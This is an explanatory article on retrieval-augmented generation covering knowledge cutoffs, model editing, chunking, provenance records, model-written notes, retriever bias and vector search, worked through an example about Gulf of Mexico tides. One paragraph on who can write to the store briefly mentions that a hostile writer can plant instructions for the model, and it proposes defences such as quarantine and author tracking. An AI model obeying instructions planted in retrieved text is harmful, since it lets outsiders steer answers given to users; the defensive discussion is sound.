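# Answering from stored explanations: retrieval, ranking and the checking of sources in language models

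## What it means to answer from stored explanations

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model can answer many questions from those numbers alone.

A language model can also answer from text that was written earlier. Help centres keep articles, encyclopedias keep entries, fact-checkers keep their verdicts and reasons, and a chat system may keep its past answers. Each of these is a stored explanation, a text written to explain something, which a later answer can reuse. The collection that a system may search is its store. In the technique usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the store for relevant passages and places them in the model's input before the model writes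 its answer. The instructions usually also ask the model to cite the passages so that readers can look them up.

### What a model knows from training

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, but this date is a poor guide to what the model can recall. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 to find the point where their answers abruptly got worse. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, that point was September 2023. OpenAI gives the cutoff as mid-2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. The answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse at two points, February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because a second round of training added only selected newer material.

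The cutoff also depends on the subject. On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues put the end of Llama 3.3's knowledge around October 2023, close to the December 2023 cutoff stated by its developer, Meta. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues tested the same model on dated US economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Both results can be right, because *Dated Data* (2024) had already found that a model's effective cutoff varies with the source of the knowledge. This is partly because a web crawl from a given year contains plenty of older material, and partly because developers remove duplicate pages imperfectly.

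A model's report of what it knows can be wrong. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that counted, where guessing would get about 27%, but it chose the option "I know this value" only 38% of the time. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. The opposite error, confidence in a wrong answer, is more dangerous to a reader. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models who coaches a team or heads a government, and checked whether signs of low confidence could pick out the facts that had changed since the cutoff. The standard methods scored 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that read the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93, so the activations hold some information about which facts are outdated, but using it requires access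 to the model's internals and a set of facts with known histories.

Correcting a fact stored in a model's weights is also difficult. Retraining a large model to update one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, is not worth the cost, so researchers have developed model editing, which changes a small part of the weights to replace that fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on two open models. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Afterwards the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets.

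Editing may harm a model's use of retrieved text. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and then gave it passages that contradicted its stored answers. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, did not change. But on facts that no edit had touched, the strength of its preference for its own answer over the passage's varied 36% less from fact to fact. Anand interprets this as a weaker ability to judge which documents to rely on. The measure is indirect, but the usual checks on editing would not have detected the change.

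The exact way to find which texts an answer came from would be to retrain the model without each training text in turn and see whether the answer changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact. The texts that scored as influential were relevant on average, but some did not contain the fact. A cruder approach is to look for matching words. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds exact matches between an answer and 4.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text in about four and a half seconds. It requires the full training data, which few developers release, and its makers warn against reading a match as a cause or a citation.

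### Moving the knowledge out of the weights

A store holds ordinary text, which an editor can date and correct in a minute and a reader can open. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name and its first general form. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, let a retriever pick the five or ten that best matched a question, and passed them to a text generator. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

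p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

A passage has more influence on the answer if the retriever gives it a high score, and an answer scores higher if several high-scoring passages make it likely. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, using pairs of questions and answers without labels showing which passage was right. Current systems more often add the passages to the input of a model that is already trained.

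"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" reports a test on 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia in the store, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the Wikipedia version and the question came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the text was enough to update the answers without retraining, although roughly three in ten were still wrong with the right text in the store.

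In the same work, however, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly using information stored in its weights. This improves accuracy, but readers can't trace those answers to a retrieved source.

### One question, from search to check

Suppose a store holds four explanations about tides. The texts and any search scores are invented for illustration.

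- E1, why most coasts have two high tides a day: "The Moon's pull raises two bulges of water on opposite sides of the Earth. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both."
- E2, why much of the northern Gulf of Mexico coast has one: "The Gulf is a nearly closed basin, and its shape weakens the twice-daily tide along much of its northern coast. What remains there is a diurnal tide."
- E3, why tides are larger at new and full moon: "The Sun, Earth and Moon are then in line, and the Sun's pull adds to the Moon's."
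- E4, what a storm surge is: "A storm's winds and low air pressure can push the sea well above the level of the predicted tide."

A user asks why Pensacola, a Florida city on the northern Gulf coast, usually gets only one high tide a day.

Some of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits long texts into chunks, the units it will search for and return. Here each explanation is short enough to be one chunk. A model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector index stores these embeddings for fast comparison.

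When the question arrives, a retriever compares it with the chunks and returns a ranked list. E1 has a good chance of ranking first because it is about high tides per day, while E2 does not mention Pensacola. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with one chunk at a time, may then move E2 to the top. The system copies the k best chunks, the top-k, into the model's input along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. These chunks are called the inserted context. If E2 is among them, the model can write that Pensacola lies on a coast where the shape of the basin weakens the twice-daily tide, and cite E2. Finally, a person or another model can check the answer by splitting it into claims, statements that can each be judged true or false on their own, and comparing each claim with the text it cites. The technique does not require this check.

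Errors early in this sequence are hard to repair later. If the retriever leaves E2 off its list, a reranker cannot bring it back. The model then has E1, which explains the opposite case, and can misapply it, answer from its weights, or decline to answer.

In the simplest systems, the designer fixes the order of steps in advance, and each question goes through them once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these pipelines from agents, which are becoming more common. In an agent, the model decides while it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. An agent that found only E1 could detect the mismatch and search again for "Gulf of Mexico tides". Agents still use the same stages, which fail in mostly the same ways.

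### How an explanation differs from a fact

"Pensacola has a diurnal tide" is a bare fact that fits in one sentence, so a search only has to find that sentence. E2 is harder to handle. It takes two sentences, and splitting the text between them would separate the cause from the effect. It also uses the term "diurnal tide" without defining it. NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, defines the term as one high and one low tide every lunar day, and "lunar day" also needs a definition (it is about 50 minutes longer than a solar day). E2 also answers only one question. It doesn't help someone who wants to know when the water will be high at Pensacola tomorrow, even though that question is about the same tide.

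Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied the retrieval of explanations. By an explanation they mean the kind of answer a person gives when asked why a data point has the label it has. Their main test was an artificial task with 500 sub-tasks. Each item is a row of 20 integers, and its label depends on whether one particular integer occurs more often in the row than another. The first number in the row, the index, identifies the sub-task. For index 962 the stored explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which means that the label depends on whether the row has more 80s than 40s if its second number is 1, and more 17s than 27s if it is 2.

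RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards, scored above 98% accuracy with retrieved explanations, about 37 points higher than without retrieval. A learned retriever did as well as an ideal one that the researchers had programmed to fetch only explanations with the matching index. Without explanations, the model reached only 87%, even with ten times as many training examples.

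The result shows that a model can learn to find and apply past explanations, but it leaves open most of what makes E2 difficult, because these "explanations" are tuples of integers. In the main version of the task, none of them is vague, outdated or wrong, and a matching index number identifies the one to retrieve. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the items, accuracy with the learned retriever dropped from 98.6% to 54.7%, barely better than guessing between two labels. In another variant, they split the content of each tuple across two explanations, so the model needed both. This is the closest their task comes to a text that relies on a definition given elsewhere, and the learned retriever scored six to eight points below the ideal one. On three existing datasets with explanations in English prose, retrieval produced no statistically significant gain.

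It is unclear how far that last result carries over to current models. They read prose far better than RoBERTa did, which should make retrieved explanations more useful to them, but they also hold more knowledge in their weights, which should make those explanations less necessary. Hase and Bansal foresaw both trends but did not say which would have the larger effect.

An explanation is also a secondary source. Whoever wrote E2 relied on tide records and other people's oceanography, not their own measurements of the Gulf. So E2 must support the answer's claim, and evidence must support E2. A checker that compares the answer with E2 tests only the first of these conditions.

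The second link is easy to test for the tides. NOAA gives two high and two low tides a day as the general pattern and names the Gulf of Mexico as an exception, with one of each. It adds that continents block the tidal bulges and leave each ocean basin with its own complicated pattern, so E1, in which coasts pass smoothly through two bulges, is a simplification. NOAA's definition of a diurnal tide is more cautious, referring only to "many areas" in the Gulf. That caution is justified, because the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coastal Engineering Manual*, EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II) (2002), classifies the tide as diurnal at Pensacola, twice-daily at Key West and mixed at Galveston, and notes that the geometry of the Gulf modifies the pull of the Moon and Sun. NOAA's prediction for the naval air station at Pensacola on 1 September 2024 has one high tide, 1.74 feet at 9:33 a.m., and one low. This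 fits the manual's classification, though one day is little evidence of the usual pattern.

If E2 had read "the whole Gulf coast" instead of "much of its northern coast", it would fully support the answer that Galveston always gets one high tide a day, but that answer would be false.

### True, supported, used

That imaginary answer about Galveston is one reason to be careful with the word "faithful", which people use in three different senses. They may mean that a claim is true, that the cited source supports it, or that the model used the source when it wrote the claim. A source supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim on the strength of that source.

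A claim can easily be true, supported by its source, or drawn from that source without being all three. The Galveston claim is supported but false. If the model writes that Pensacola usually gets one high tide a day and cites E1, the claim is true but E1 does not support it. If it cites E2 for the effect of the basin's shape, the claim is true and E2 supports it, but the model may have had the whole account in its weights and not needed E2.

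In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a system that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites two documents, one that says Berlin is the capital and one that praises its nightlife. The second document doesn't support the answer. The first does, but the citation would look the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had the answer and then found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

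Much other work calls an answer "faithful" if it contains only what the inserted context supports. This sense is more common and more convenient, since a checker can judge it from the texts without knowing what happened inside the model. But a faithful answer in this sense may be false, and the sources it cites may have played no part in producing it.

Whether the model used the source matters when somebody edits the store. If an editor corrects a mistake in E2, an answer that depends on E2 changes too, but an answer that came from the weights stays the same and may still cite E2.

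## Preparing the store of explanations

A correction to E2 reaches readers only if the store holds one current copy of E2 that a search can find. Most of the work this requires happens before anyone asks a question. Somebody decides which texts may enter the store. Software then splits the long ones, restores the context each piece lost, and records where it came from. Duplicates and outdated versions must be removed at the start and again whenever a text changes.

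### Deciding what may enter

Even a true and well-written text can make others harder to find, because every text in the store competes for the top places in a search. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, measured recall@100, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first 100 results. With plain chunks and one of their three embedding models, recall@100 fell from 83% to 57% when a collection of web pages grew from 10,000 to a million. On Wikipedia articles, the same growth lowered it only from 99% to 95%. The loss in recall varies a great deal with the store's contents, so an operator has to test for it.

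For the tide store, a sensible rule would admit a text if users ask the question it answers and somebody has agreed to keep it current. E4 is a borderline case because it explains storm surges, which are not tides, and it shares enough words with the other three texts to turn up in searches where it isn't relevant. But people ask why the sea stood higher than the tide table predicted, and no other text in the store answers that.

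A small store may not need searching. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) advises developers with less than about 200,000 tokens of material, or 500 pages, to put all of it in the prompt. The four tide explanations would fit within that limit more than a thousand times over. Splitting and searching start to matter for larger stores, such as a help centre with thousands of articles.

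### Where to cut

An embedding has the same length whether it represents one sentence or a whole book. The embedding of a long article on several subjects therefore captures mainly the dominant themes and loses much of the detail, as Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. Cutting the article into chunks gives each part its own embedding.

The simplest method makes every chunk the same length, even if that splits a word. A cut at 100 characters would end E2's first chunk four letters into the word "northern". Designers reduce this problem with overlap, which repeats the end of one chunk at the start of the next. According to *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), overlapping chunks by half makes a cut less likely to split the relevant words, but it doubles the size of the index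 and a search may return two chunks from the same stretch of text.

Cutting only between sentences avoids broken words, but it can still break an explanation. E2 would become two chunks:

- "The Gulf is a nearly closed basin, and its shape weakens the twice-daily tide along much of its northern coast."
- "What remains there is a diurnal tide."

The short chunk contains the term that answers the Pensacola question, but not the name of the coast that "there" refers to. Nothing in it matches Florida or the Gulf, and a model that received only this chunk could apply it to any coast in the world.

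Authors usually put a heading or a paragraph break where one thought ends, so splitting documents there keeps more explanations in one piece. The largest measured advantage for this approach comes from *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026), which compared 36 ways of splitting documents in six subjects. Pairs of neighbouring paragraphs scored 0.459 on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to relevant results near the top of the list, and chunks of fixed character length scored 0.244.

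That comparison overstates the advantage of paragraphs. The fixed chunks were only 100 characters long, shorter than E2's first sentence, and few answers fit in that space. The model that judged the results gave full marks only to a chunk that completely supported the reference answer.

*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) removed this advantage by giving the fixed-length chunks the same average length as the sections they were compared with, about 250 tokens. Its score measures how much of the evidence the top ten chunks cover, again with more credit for higher-ranked chunks. A language model chose the section boundaries after the headings had been removed from the texts. Cutting at these boundaries raised the score by 0.041, to 0.403, on 200 Wikipedia articles, and by 0.019, to 0.117, on 1,585 research papers. Cutting at the original headings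 did slightly better on Wikipedia and no better on the papers, so the method can also be used on a store of plain text.

Other comparisons found less benefit from complex chunking methods. Caspari and colleagues tested eight methods and found that none was consistently best. On a million web pages, with the same embedding model as before, fixed-length chunks reached a recall@100 of 57%. Semantic chunking, which starts a new chunk where the similarity between neighbouring sentences drops, reached 48%. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that fixed-length chunking was by far the fastest method and was competitive with more complex ones when a model wrote answers from the chunks.

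Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Caspari and colleagues count a search as successful if it finds the right document, whichever chunk matched the question, so a search that returns only the half of E2 without the cause still succeeds. Kuehlkamp and colleagues score the passage itself, which is closer to what an explanation needs, but they did not test whether the gain leads to better answers.

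Some methods use a language model to decide where to cut. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, compared several, including LumberChunker, in which the model marks where the topic shifts. LumberChunker was the best method for finding a passage inside one long novel with all four embedding models, and with one of them it scored 0.564, against 0.457 for splitting by paragraph. It was no better than paragraph splitting for finding the right document in a collection, and it processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for paragraph splitting.

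The same tests included propositions, which are single facts that a language model extracts from the text. Propositions did worst at finding documents, with an average nDCG of 0.389 against 0.495 for paragraphs on one embedding model. This is a reason for caution when preparing a store of explanations, because a list of separate facts about the Gulf would not show the causal links between them.

Zhou and colleagues also provide indirect evidence for leaving short texts whole. Paragraph splitting scored highest with three of the four embedding models, and it probably left most of the scientific abstracts and forum posts in their collections unsplit. The tide explanations are shorter still and are best stored whole.

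### Giving the pieces their context back

Longer texts need to be split into chunks, and some chunks will then contain a "there" or a "this company" that refers to something outside the chunk. One fix is to add the missing information to the chunk. For each chunk, Anthropic's method gives a language model the whole document and asks for a short description that places the chunk within it. The software puts this description, usually 50 to 100 tokens long, in front of the chunk before computing the embedding and building the keyword index. The broken half of E2 might become: "From an explanation of why much of the northern Gulf of Mexico coast has one high tide a day. What remains there is a diurnal tide."

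Anthropic reported the effect as a failure rate, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks. Averaged across several kinds of text, the rate fell from 5.7% to 3.7% when the embeddings included the descriptions. Adding a keyword search over the chunks and their descriptions lowered it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker lowered it to 1.9%. Only the drop to 3.7% measures the effect of the descriptions alone, since the later figures also reflect the keyword search and reranker.

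The other repair, late chunking, changes the order of work. Normally software cuts the text first and the embedding model reads each chunk alone. In late chunking the model reads the whole document, or as much as it can take at once, and produces a vector for every token. Software then marks the chunk boundaries and averages the vectors inside each one:

embedding of chunk c = (1/n) × Σ h(t), summed over the n tokens t in c

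The model now computes the vector h(t) for "there" from text that also includes "northern coast", so the chunk's embedding can include some of that meaning. The chunk's text stays the same, so a model that receives it later still gets an unexplained "there".

Conti, Faysse and colleagues (2025) tested both repairs in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage*, using passages with the same defect as the broken half of E2. For one task, they had a language model remove the subject's name from all but the first chunk of each football article. On a scale of 0 to 100, a standard embedding model scored 19.1. Model-written descriptions raised this to 53.9 and late chunking to 54.6. Producing the descriptions took about 1,900 milliseconds per document, compared with 16 for late chunking.

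Late chunking can also make retrieval worse. On a set of medical questions about COVID-19, it cut the score from 61.7 to 40.0, while the descriptions left it almost unchanged at 60.7. Conti and colleagues think these questions match exact technical terms in the chunk, so the surrounding text only adds noise. They recovered most of the loss by training the embedding model to keep chunks of the same document distinct.

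Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern. Late chunking improved document retrieval by 3% to 6% on average, but it made finding the right passage within a book 4% to 53% worse, with every embedding model. They suspect that chunks from one document become too alike when each carries the theme of the whole. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that titles and summaries can outweigh the chunk they are meant to help.

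Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, compared the two repairs on a fifth of a medical collection and got nDCG scores of 0.317 for the descriptions and 0.309 for late chunking. The difference is too small to show which repair is better, especially since the descriptions were also combined with keyword search and a reranker.

A repair that needs much less computation is to put the document's title or section heading in front of each chunk. To check whether such a prefix helps because of its meaning or just because it adds words, Kuehlkamp and colleagues gave some chunks headings from unrelated documents. The wrong headings made no difference on Wikipedia and lowered the score on research papers. The right headings raised the score by about 0.01 on both, and most of the gain came from the top-level heading alone. In the same experiment, fixed-length chunks with model-written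 descriptions scored below section-based chunks with no prefix, though only slightly on the papers (0.114 against 0.117). Caspari and colleagues likewise found that titles performed well in most settings. A language model generating 100 tokens a second would need four seconds to write Anthropic-style descriptions for each of their documents.

These results are compatible, because Conti and colleagues deliberately removed the names, while ordinary prose repeats its subject often enough that its chunks need less added context. A reasonable order is to cut at headings, add the title to the start of each chunk, and then read a sample of chunks to see whether they make sense alone. If many don't, model-written descriptions are worth adding. E2 needs the title even when it isn't split, because its text mentions only "the Gulf" and there are several gulfs.

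A description can also introduce errors of its own. If the model had written "the whole Gulf coast", the store would have attributed that mistake to E2's author. So the system should keep the description in a separate field for searching and cite only the original words. When a chunk is unclear without its description, the system can give the model the full surrounding paragraph instead.

### What to record about each text

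Splitting produces thousands of fragments that look alike, so each needs a record of its origin. *The Knowledge Layer Model* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard for these records and gives a good reason to make them thorough. If somebody overwrites a document after a system has cited it, nobody can check the citation, even if it pointed to exactly the right passage.

The record for E2 might look like this, with invented entries.

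| Field | Entry for E2 | The later decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Author and approver | A staff oceanographer; the tides editor | Whom to ask when a reader disputes the text |
| Dates | Written March 2023, last checked May 2026 | Which of two conflicting texts to prefer, and when to review this one |
| Version and fingerprint | Version 3, with a code computed from its exact characters | Whether a checker is reading the same words the model received |
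| Scope | Northern Gulf of Mexico; regular tides, not storms | Whether to leave E2 out when the question is about somewhere else |
| Evidence | Tide records from Pensacola; an engineering manual | Whether E2 is itself right, and whether another text relies on the same source |
| Written by | A person | How much checking it needs before entry, and whether other texts may cite it |
| Position | Whole text, one chunk | Where a reader should look in the original |

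Software can fill in most of these fields, but scope takes judgement. "Northern Gulf of Mexico" is a fair summary of E2, but Galveston is also on the northern Gulf and has a mixed tide. A careful editor would list the places the evidence covers, because using a true passage about the wrong place is among the harder errors to catch later.

Ozturk and Aydiner require a system to record that a measurement is unavailable, and why, and never to substitute a default value. The same rule suits dates, because import software that stamps undated articles with the date of import can make old text look new.

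So far, the case for these fields rests mostly on design arguments. Ozturk and Aydiner have specified tests of whether a reviewer could recover the evidence behind an old answer after an update, but they haven't run them.

### Duplicates and old versions

Identical copies are easy to find because they have identical fingerprints, but near-copies are harder. A common method for finding them compares embeddings and flags pairs above a similarity threshold. However, nearly identical texts can differ in the one detail that matters. Conti and colleagues note that businesses often hold templated documents that differ mainly in a year or a company name. Similarly, a version of E2 that read "the whole Gulf coast" would look like a duplicate of the correct version. Software can propose the pairs, but a person or a careful model should compare the wording before anything is deleted.

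Copies take up places in the top-k that different, useful texts could have had. They also look like agreement. If five websites have copied E2 and the store imports every copy, a model will find five passages that support one claim, although only one person ever looked at the evidence. The evidence field shows this when somebody has filled it in.

An outdated store can be worse than none. In *RAM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a small Llama 2 model 462 questions, many about facts that had changed. It got 36% right from its weights alone, 34% when it retrieved from outdated notes and 64% when it retrieved from updated ones. On a second set, made up mostly of questions that combine several facts, the figures were 13%, 9% and 36%. Stronger models may be better at doubting an old passage, but they can only do so if something in the input shows its age.

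When an editor corrects E2, the new version should replace the old one in the search index in a single step, so that no search returns both. The old text belongs in an archive outside the index, where reviewers can still see what earlier answers cited. How often to check a text depends on its subject. E2 can go years without review because the Gulf's shape changes slowly, but an article about refund rules needs checking more often.

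The repairs described above increase the computation needed after an edit. With late chunking, every embedding depends on the whole document, so changing one sentence can mean recomputing all of them, and model-written descriptions may need rewriting for the same reason. Caspari and colleagues warn that computationally heavy methods may make it impractical to re-index large or frequently changing collections.

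A store that changes hourly could do without a vector index if an agent searches the files directly, because an edited file is searchable as soon as somebody saves it. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026), in *Keyword search is all you need*, tested an agent that searches files with keyword commands. On five sets of documents, its answers were on average 91% as correct as those of a standard RAG system, with the older Claude 3 Sonnet writing the answers in both systems.

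### Explanations written by models

A language model can fill gaps in a store faster than human writers can. It can turn a solved support case into an article, keep notes on its own mistakes, or summarise a set of documents as a wiki. The system can then reuse this work for later questions, and sometimes return a stored answer unchanged.

Li and colleagues built a system in which a model tries a question, receives a hint if it is wrong, tries again, and then writes a note about what it learned. It can use these notes on later questions. Its score rose from 36% to 60% on the first set of questions and from 13% to 49% on the second, but part of the gain came from the hints. In a fairer test of the notes, the model learned from one question and then answered related ones. The notes raised its score from 57% to 62% on the first set and from 44% to 72% on the second.

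However, the hints came from a simulated teacher with access to the right answer, so a wrong note was unlikely to be kept. Most deployed systems have no such teacher. Li and colleagues also reject storing all feedback, because a memory that only grows becomes slow and inaccurate to search.

Without a reliable correction, one stored error can lead to others. Suppose a model misreads E2 and answers that the whole Gulf coast has one high tide a day, and the system saves the answer as E5. A month later somebody asks about Galveston, and E5 matches the question better than E2 because its wording is broader. The new answer cites E5, which fully supports it. If the system saves this answer too, the store contains two wrong texts that agree with each other. The same can happen in an agent's memory, where a mistaken note about one task becomes a premise of the next, and in a wiki whose pages a model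 writes partly from its other pages.

The record of origin can stop this. E5's evidence field should point to E2, and checking E5 against E2 before entry would catch the difference between "the whole" and "much of". A store can also have a rule against using one model-written text as evidence for another. This is less convenient, but it means that every chain of evidence ends in something outside the model.

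Retrievers may add to the problem by ranking model-written text too high. According to *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Dai and colleagues discovered in 2024 that retrievers built on pretrained language models tend to rank such text above human writing, an effect they named source bias. One possible explanation is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. *Perplexity Trap* argues that retrievers overrate passages with low perplexity, which model-written text tends to have.

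Later work disputes that a preference for model-written text is a fixed property of retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human and model-written versions of the same texts. Retrievers trained without labelled examples showed no uniform preference. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions with labelled passages, consistently shifted the rankings towards the model-written versions, and training on model-written text produced a strong bias. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that superficial features of passages happen to predict relevance in the training data, so retrievers learn them as a shortcut that favours model-written text.

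If training causes the bias, it will differ from one retriever to another. To measure it, an operator can have a model paraphrase a few hundred human explanations, index both versions, and count how often the paraphrase ranks higher. If it does so far more than half the time, E5 could outrank E2 on style alone. Researchers have proposed correcting the retriever's scores or adjusting how the model writes, but an operator who finds a strong bias may do better to change retrievers.

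It is important to know who can write to the store, because anyone who can add a text can influence every answer for which that text ranks highly, without changing the model. There are often more writers than the operator thinks. Besides the editors, they include customers whose comments the system imports, the owners of any website it crawls, and the model itself. An agent that takes notes on its conversations lets each user write to its memory, and if users share that memory, the agent can use one user's false statement to answer another. A hostile writer can also plant instructions for the model to follow.

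An operator can hold new texts from outside in a separate area until somebody approves them, and can keep notes from one user's conversations out of everyone else's searches. The author field lets the operator remove everything a compromised account has added, along with any model-written text that cites that material.

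## Indexing explanations as vectors, and what one vector cannot capture

E2 explains Pensacola's tide but doesn't contain the word "Pensacola", so a search for that word would miss it. An embedding model avoids this problem by giving every text a position in space, learned so that a question and the text that answers it lie close together. This position, called the embedding, is a list of numbers, usually between several hundred and 4,096 of them. To find an explanation, the system looks for the stored points nearest to the question.

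Indexing each text as a single vector works well enough that most RAG systems rely on it. But that vector has to represent the text for every question someone might ask about it, and research since 2025 has made the resulting limits much clearer.

### Ranking by angle

The usual way to compare a question with a chunk is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two vectors:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

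The dot product q · c multiplies the matching numbers of the two lists and adds up the results, and |q| is the length of q. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones. Most models scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

Three invented numbers per text are enough to show the ranking. The question about Pensacola has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0).

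| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| E2, one high tide on the northern Gulf | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| E1, two high tides on most coasts | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.80 |
| E4, storm surge | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| E3, larger tides at new and full moon | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 |

For E2 the sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. These numbers are for a model that has learned to connect Pensacola with the Gulf. A model without that association could easily rank E1 first.

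Only the order of similarity scores matters, so a score of 0.48 does not mean that E4 is 48% relevant or has a 48% chance of being right. Every question has a nearest chunk, even if the question is about refund rules and the store is about tides.

### How a model learns the positions

An embedding model starts as a language model that produces one vector for each token it reads. In the models that Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained for *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, a final layer converts these vectors to the desired number of dimensions and then averages them into one. Before the model is trained for search, these averaged vectors are a poor guide to which text answers which question.

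Training uses pairs, each made up of a question and a passage known to answer it. For each question q, the software computes the similarity s to the right passage, c⁺, and to several other passages, the negatives c⁻. It then computes the contrastive loss, given here in the form used in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026):

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, c⁻)/τ) ) ]

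The fraction is the right passage's share of the total weight. The loss is 0 when that share is 1, and it rises as more of the weight goes to the negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the weights.

If E2 is the right passage for the Pensacola question, the other three are negatives, and τ = 0.1, then E2's share is 0.82 and the loss is 0.19. If E1 had scored 0.96 and E2 0.80, E2's share would be 0.17 and the loss 1.79. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the question's similarity to E2 and lowers its similarity to each negative in proportion to that negative's share. E1 holds 0.167, E4 0.007 and E3 0.002, so almost all of the lowering applies to E1. With τ = 1 the three would hold 0.28, 0.20 and 0.18, and much of the lowering would apply to E4 and E3, which were already unlikely to outrank E2. Killingback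 and colleagues used τ = 0.02 for one of their two model families.

The negatives therefore determine what the model learns to tell apart. Passages that answer other questions are easy to collect, but most are as unrelated to the question as an article on refunds. The model learns more from hard negatives such as E1, which are on the same subject but answer a different question. They are also riskier, because a passage labelled as wrong may be a good answer that nobody marked. For that reason, Killingback and colleagues left hard negatives out of this loss for their other model family.

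### Searching without comparing everything

Comparing the question with every chunk is called exact search. For the tide store it takes 12 multiplications. For a help centre with 10,000 chunks of 1,024 numbers each, it takes about ten million. An ordinary processor finishes these in milliseconds, so a small store doesn't need a faster method.

The work of an exact search grows in proportion to the size of the store, however. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a collection of 83.1 million items cut from historical newspapers, each with a text embedding of 256 numbers. For each question, an exact search would have to read about 85 gigabytes of text embeddings and do 21 billion multiplications, and a busy service may receive hundreds of questions a second.

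Shortcuts that still guarantee finding the nearest vectors do not help much. According to *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), vectors become nearly perpendicular to one another as the number of dimensions grows, so a search can safely rule out few of them without checking. But real texts may vary in far fewer ways than their vectors have dimensions, which leaves some structure that approximate search can exploit, though it will sometimes miss a near neighbour.

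One common method of indexing vectors for search, called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), builds a layered graph in which each vector has links to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a random fraction of the vectors in the layer below, up to a handful at the top.

1. It starts from a fixed vector in the top layer, compares the question with that vector's neighbours, and moves to the closest one. It repeats this until no neighbour is closer.
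2. It drops to the layer below at the same vector and continues. The upper layers have few vectors, so their links are long and the search covers most of the distance in a few steps.
3. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far, perhaps 100, and examines the neighbours of each. It stops when the closest candidate it has not yet examined is further away than the worst one on the list.

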